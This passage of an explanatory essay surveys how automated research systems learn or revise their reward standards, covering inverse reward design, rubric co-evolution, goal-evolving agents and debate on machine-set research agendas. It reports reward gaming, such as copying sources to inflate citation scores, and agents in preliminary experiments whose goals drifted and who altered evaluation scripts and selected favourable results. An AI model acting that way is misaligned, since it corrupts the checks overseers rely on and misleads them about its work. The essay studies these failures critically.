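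This doesn't make neglected papers a good bet. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), the chance that a deeply neglected paper will gain recognition falls steeply the longer it is neglected. Recognition also depends on the audience. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) ranked papers by how late they were recognised in patents and, separately, in other papers. Only 5% of the top 1% on the first list were also in the top 1% on the second.

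One could reply that the standard never changed. Perhaps the goal was always to help later science, and people underestimated how much Pearson's method would help once computers could apply it to large datasets. On that view, an automated researcher needs to revise its estimates of value but not its goal. Some of the methods below revise only the estimates, and others rewrite the criteria themselves.

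### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that the designer made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that someone wrote down as evidence about the reward they wanted. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind:

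P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing that reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a lab writes a reward without mentioning animals, because the projects it is meant for all run on computers. The true reward might subtract 0, 1 or 5 points for an animal experiment. All three versions would have led to the same choices among computer projects, so the stated reward provides no evidence about which is right. If the three were equally likely at the start, they still are. Now suppose a project comes up that uses animals and would otherwise be worth 3 points.

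| | No penalty | Small penalty | Large penalty | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Drop it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then decide | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 |

A system that takes the stated reward literally or maximises the average runs the project, while one that plans for the worst case drops it. Asking raises the average from 1 to 1.67, so the system should ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than 0.67 points.

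Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the worst-case rule on a simulated robot. The designer's reward covered grass, dirt and a target but not lava, which made up 5% of the test maps. A robot using the rule entered lava less often than one that followed the designer's reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that knew only the three familiar terrains.

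The worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". Penalising disagreement between judges has the same drawback in research, and asking is again the better option. The method also needs its candidates to include a reasonable approximation of the true reward, which is difficult if nobody has yet thought of the quality that will turn out to matter.

Later work made it easier for the designer to supply the evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer choose between candidate rewards and learns from each choice. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the system combines them into one estimate. A lab could similarly state separately what it values in a drug trial and in a theory paper, without looking for a formula that covers both.

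*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the exchange between person and machine as a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what is rewarded. Both can therefore gain if the person teaches and the machine learns. The person may even choose a second-best action because it is more informative. For example, a scientist might pick a slightly worse project to show that she values soundness over novelty. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that teaching this way can be harder than doing the task well, since the teacher also has to consider how the machine learns.

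The game assumes that the person knows the true reward and that it never changes. That is plausible for someone who wants a robot to stay out of lava, but less plausible for research, where the value of a result may only become clear decades later. No chemist in 1958 could have told a machine how much graphite oxide would matter in 2007.

### Retraining the judge as the policy changes

Another approach is to keep retraining the judge on the policy's latest outputs, which, according to Gao's scaling formula, should delay overoptimisation. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) does this in rounds. A model learns to write rubrics that suit the current policy's answers, the policy trains on those rubrics, and the rubric writer then trains on the updated policy's answers.

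A fixed rubric can also stop producing a useful signal. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that a strict one may give every early answer the same low score, so the policy can't learn which answers were better. Retraining on a fixed schedule doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model alternated between answering questions and writing rubrics. The share of test prompts that produced groups of answers with identical rewards rose from 32% after 200 steps to 44% after 1,000.

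Identical rewards may mean that the answers are all alike, or that they differ and the rubric fails to separate them. To tell these cases apart, Chen and colleagues' system, RACE, measures how varied the answers are. It trains the rubric writer only on cases where the answers differ, and only when high, nearly identical rewards have become common. RACE beat the best fixed schedule on all eight test tasks, in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions.

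RACE is less able to correct a judge that is wrong. The rubric writer's reward is roughly

new gap between two answers / old gap between the same answers

with limits of −1 and 1. The gap is negative if the new rubric reverses the old order. So if the old rubric preferred a flashy proposal to a sound one, a better rubric that reversed them would lose reward. If the old rubric scored them equally, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which one the new rubric should favour. This can make an existing standard more sensitive, but discourages a change of mind.

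Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, use outside information to revise the rubric. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write reports from the scientific literature and the web. At each training step, another model reads several of these reports and the search results behind them, then writes new criteria. Some reward strengths the rubric had missed, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score.

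Training without the new criteria lowered average performance by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. The final model averaged 65.6, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement probably came from the rest of the training. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always mean better test results.

To keep the rubric short, Shao and colleagues' system retains the new criteria whose scores vary most between reports. This could be a problem for research proposals. If none of the proposals has a control group, a criterion requiring one gives them all the same score, so the system would drop it when the policy most needs it. Shao and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model write an initial set of criteria after a web search and keeping that set throughout training.

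### Letting the system rewrite its own goals

SAGA, the system described in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025), uses its results to change its goals directly. An inner loop searches for designs with high scores. In an outer loop, language-model agents examine the best designs, propose new objectives and write code to score them.

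For a new antibiotic, the scientists asked for activity against the bacterium *E. coli*, low toxicity and a structure unlike existing drugs. A version of the system with fixed objectives pushed predicted activity so far that its molecules were much less drug-like. The full system found that its candidates with high activity had poor drug-likeness, and that many candidates contained chemical groups the body would break down quickly. It then added a score for metabolic stability.

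Du and colleagues made and tested 28 of the resulting molecules. Four inhibited bacterial growth by more than 80% when used at a high dose alongside a compound that makes the bacteria's outer membrane more permeable. Only one of the four did little harm to human cells at its effective dose. It is very different from known antibiotics but still needs to be more potent.

A second project provides better evidence about the revised standard. SAGA designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to bind a protein involved in cancer. Three bound it in laboratory tests. The combined score that SAGA had developed separated the binders from the non-binders (p = 0.03), which no single existing measure did. The result needs repeating because there were only three binders, but revised standards should be tested in this way.

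It is less clear that the objectives have to change during the search. The version of SAGA with fixed objectives had none for drug-likeness, so it may have done badly simply because its list was incomplete. When the team gave SAGA's final objectives to an older molecule-design program, that program improved too. A good list of objectives may therefore be enough, wherever it comes from. One way to find out what the list should include is to watch a search go wrong.

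Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, made a more direct comparison. Their system designed programs for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy many conditions. Language models wrote 42 objectives for judging the designs, and each objective ranked them all. Its weight in the combined ranking was

wᵢ ∝ max(median agreement with the other objectives, 0) × 0.9^age

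so an objective that is five rounds old keeps 59% of its original weight. Another agent could raise or lower these weights. The team measured success by the largest puzzle that each search could solve more than half the time.

| Standard that guided the search | Variables in the largest solved puzzle |
|---|---|
| None (the starting program) | 453 |
| Evolving objectives | 1,280 and 1,810 in two runs |
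| Evolving objectives, without the agent that adjusts weights | 905 |
| One fixed expert formula | 2,560 and 640 in two runs |
| Fixed success rate on small puzzles | 453 |

The best and worst results both came from fixed standards. The expert formula extrapolated from small puzzles, so it could rank a design highly without tests on larger ones. It ranked one design second of 414 although nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables, whereas the evolving objectives ranked it 172nd. With one or two runs each, the comparison can't show which approach is better on average, but it suggests that revising the standard protects against a bad formula more than it improves on a good one.

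In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) went further and withheld the goal from their system. The system writes reward programs for agents in simulated mazes and for a robot arm, then trains an agent on each program. A vision model compares the agents' behaviour in a tournament, and the system then rewrites the programs. In one maze task, the vision model picked the more successful agent in 169 of 180 comparisons (93.9%). Two versions without tournaments stopped early because they misclassified the task as solved. The researchers could detect these mistakes because each task had a true measure of success, hidden from the system. Research problems often lack such a measure.

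### Taste as an estimate of what an experiment will teach

Decision theory offers a way for results to change priorities without anyone rewriting the criteria. The value of an experiment's information is

(expected value of the best choice after seeing the result) − (value of the best choice now)

Suppose a risky project has a 30% chance of working and is worth 10 points if it does and nothing otherwise, while a safe project is worth 2. Without further information, the lab should choose the risky one, which is worth 3 on average. A pilot study that reveals whether the method works raises the expected value to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The pilot therefore adds 1.4 points, so the lab should run it only if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

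All of the pilot's value comes from the chance of a negative result, because a positive one would leave the plan unchanged. If there were no safe project and the risky one cost nothing to try, the lab would try it whatever the pilot showed. The pilot would then be worth nothing, even though its result would be just as surprising. This way of measuring value has an advantage over Bayesian surprise, which doesn't depend on whether a changed belief affects any decision.

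Researchers can seldom do this calculation, so one can think of taste as a learned shortcut for it. After each experiment, the system compares the value it forecast with how much the result improved later decisions. If pilots it valued at 1.4 points turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it lowers its estimate for similar ones. Priorities then shift as knowledge grows, because once a lab has discovered something, another experiment that would only show the same thing has little value. This solves the earlier problem of rewarding a discovery twice.

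The evidence for training taste this way is still indirect. Laboratory results redirected the search for peptides in GALILEO, and models' forecasts of experimental results have improved slowly. A system that wrongly considers one kind of experiment useless will stop running it and never learn otherwise, so it has to spend part of its budget on experiments it ranks low. Experience can correct the system's view of how to reach a goal, but someone still has to decide how much each goal is worth, including the 10 points and the 2 points in the calculation.

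### Does the single number return one level up?

Each of these methods relies on a standard that it doesn't revise. RACE trains its rubric writer on a single number from a frozen judge. Zhang and colleagues let 42 objectives evolve, but combined them into one ranking and compared the searches by a measure people had chosen. They acknowledge that a higher objective for choosing objectives "simply pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level".

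The problem may be milder when a system chooses a standard, because it has far fewer standards than ideas to choose from. In the earlier example with normal errors, picking the best of 1,000 ideas overrates the winner by 2.3 points, while picking the best of ten standards would overrate the winner by 1.1. The system can also wait for better evidence, such as a replication, before choosing a standard. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists several systems that assess a revised method by the improvements it later produces. But a mistake in choosing a standard affects every idea that the standard then ranks.

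It is also hard to tell whether a revised standard has improved or only drifted. *ARCO* (2026), which trains a judge and an agent together, penalises the judge for moving away from the language of its original rubrics. Without the penalty, the judge could reduce its training loss by writing meaningless text. But the penalty depends only on distance, so it discourages an improvement as much as an equally large corruption. Relying on agreement among objectives doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues warn that a majority of similar objectives can raise one another's weights even if they all share the same mistake.

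Probability theory offers a partial test of whether a system's revisions come from learning. If the system is learning about a fixed goal, its current estimates should already include everything it can foresee, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of its next revision from what the system already knows. If its revisions reliably favour cheaper experiments, or whatever it already does well, something other than learning is probably driving them. The test doesn't work when the goal is changing, so people have to judge the change, and they will judge it poorly if they have already adopted the system's metric as their own.

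Developers can at least make changes easy to undo. The agent in *Organon* (2026) revised its own research process on all 21 of its tasks, typically 11 times per run, and reversed some changes after measuring their effects. Allowing more freedom is dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, their agents' goals drifted, and the agents altered evaluation scripts and selected favourable results.

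### Learning from a literature that AI helped to write

New data can mislead a judge if the system's own choices produced it. Suppose one topic makes up 60% of the papers in a field. In each generation, AI writes half of the new papers and picks this topic 80% of the time. People write the other half and choose topics in the same proportions as the previous generation's papers. The topic's share of new papers rises to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70% in the first generation, then to 75% and 77.5% in the next two.

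The share levels off at 80% because the AI's preference is fixed. If developers retrain the AI on each generation of papers, it may exaggerate whatever is already popular. In the second row of the table, the AI squares the odds, turning a 3-to-2 lead in the literature into a 9-to-4 preference.

| Share of new papers | Start | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference of 80% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
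| Retrained on each generation | 60% | 64.6% | 70.8% | 78.1% | 85.4% |

In the second row, the topic's share rises more slowly at first but approaches 100%. Neither calculation depends on whether the topic is good, yet the later papers would give a judge trained on them growing evidence that it is. People could stop this growth by avoiding crowded topics. If they wrote only 40% of their own papers on this one, its share would stay at 60%. Developers could also label AI-written papers and train the judge on experimental outcomes instead of the number of papers.

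### Should machines decide what is worth pursuing?

The philosopher Donal Khosrowi considers such feedback one of four problems with systems that predict discoveries or recommend research. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* starts from the idea that a successful recommendation changes what it seems to predict. It may speed up good work, lead to good work that people would have missed, or prevent wasted effort. It may also draw people into bad projects or away from good ones.

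Once people follow a judge's advice, its accuracy can't distinguish these effects. When the citation-trained judge predicted the success of later papers, its predictions could not have influenced them. If thousands of labs used it, the same accuracy might only mean that researchers do what it recommends. Khosrowi accepts that a recommender needs some influence to be useful, but wants evidence about where that influence leads. A funder could collect such evidence by giving recommendations to a random half of its research groups, though the other half might still hear about them.

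Khosrowi's second concern is that nobody knows exactly what these systems predict. Two ideas may be likely to appear together in a paper because they fit together, or because two well-funded institutes collaborate. In either case, it is a fallacy to infer that a likely combination is worth studying. Developers can avoid some of this problem by asking experts directly. Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn had 110 research group leaders rate 4,400 AI-generated ideas, and nearly a quarter of the ideas scored four or five out of five for interest. Such ratings depend less on funding patterns, but an interesting idea isn't necessarily worth pursuing.

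The third concern is that systems trained on past work will recommend familiar combinations and make science more uniform. But a system by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans maps which researchers know about which materials and uses this to suggest "alien" hypotheses that people are unlikely to reach on their own. Sourati and Evans report that these hypotheses did better than published discoveries. This is a good answer to the charge that such systems can only imitate, but it doesn't settle whether they can produce new concepts. Khosrowi adds that an idea isn't worth pursuing merely because nobody else would pursue it.

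Finally, choosing problems involves social, moral and political values, for example when deciding which diseases deserve attention first. Machines may be bad at inferring these values. A more principled objection, on which Khosrowi takes no side, is that a discovery is significant partly because people decided that it was. If so, machines could not make that decision however much they improved. Someone who thinks science aims only at truth can reject this objection and let whoever finds truth fastest set the agenda.

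One reply is that human science already has all four problems, with its fashions, biased funding and conservative reviewers. Khosrowi answers that automation standardises such faults and spreads them more widely, but concedes that they may be easier to correct in a machine. Both points seem right, since copies of one automated judge share the same blind spots, unlike human reviewers, but developers can test and retrain the judge.

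Khosrowi doubts that people can set the goals and leave machines to carry them out, because researchers often discover their goals along the way. Machines' recommendations can also contain hidden values, and researchers in a hurry to publish have little reason to examine them. SAGA partly addresses the first problem, because people can revise its goals after every round. In one mode, scientists help analyse the results and choose the next objectives. In another, they only comment on the analysis. In the third, the system analyses the results and chooses the objectives without them.

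The pressure to work quickly is harder to deal with. In the antibiotic project, all three modes of the system found drug-like molecules with high predicted activity, so a busy lab might see little reason to keep its scientists involved. But even when the system ran alone, people had supplied its original goals and the tests its molecules had to pass.
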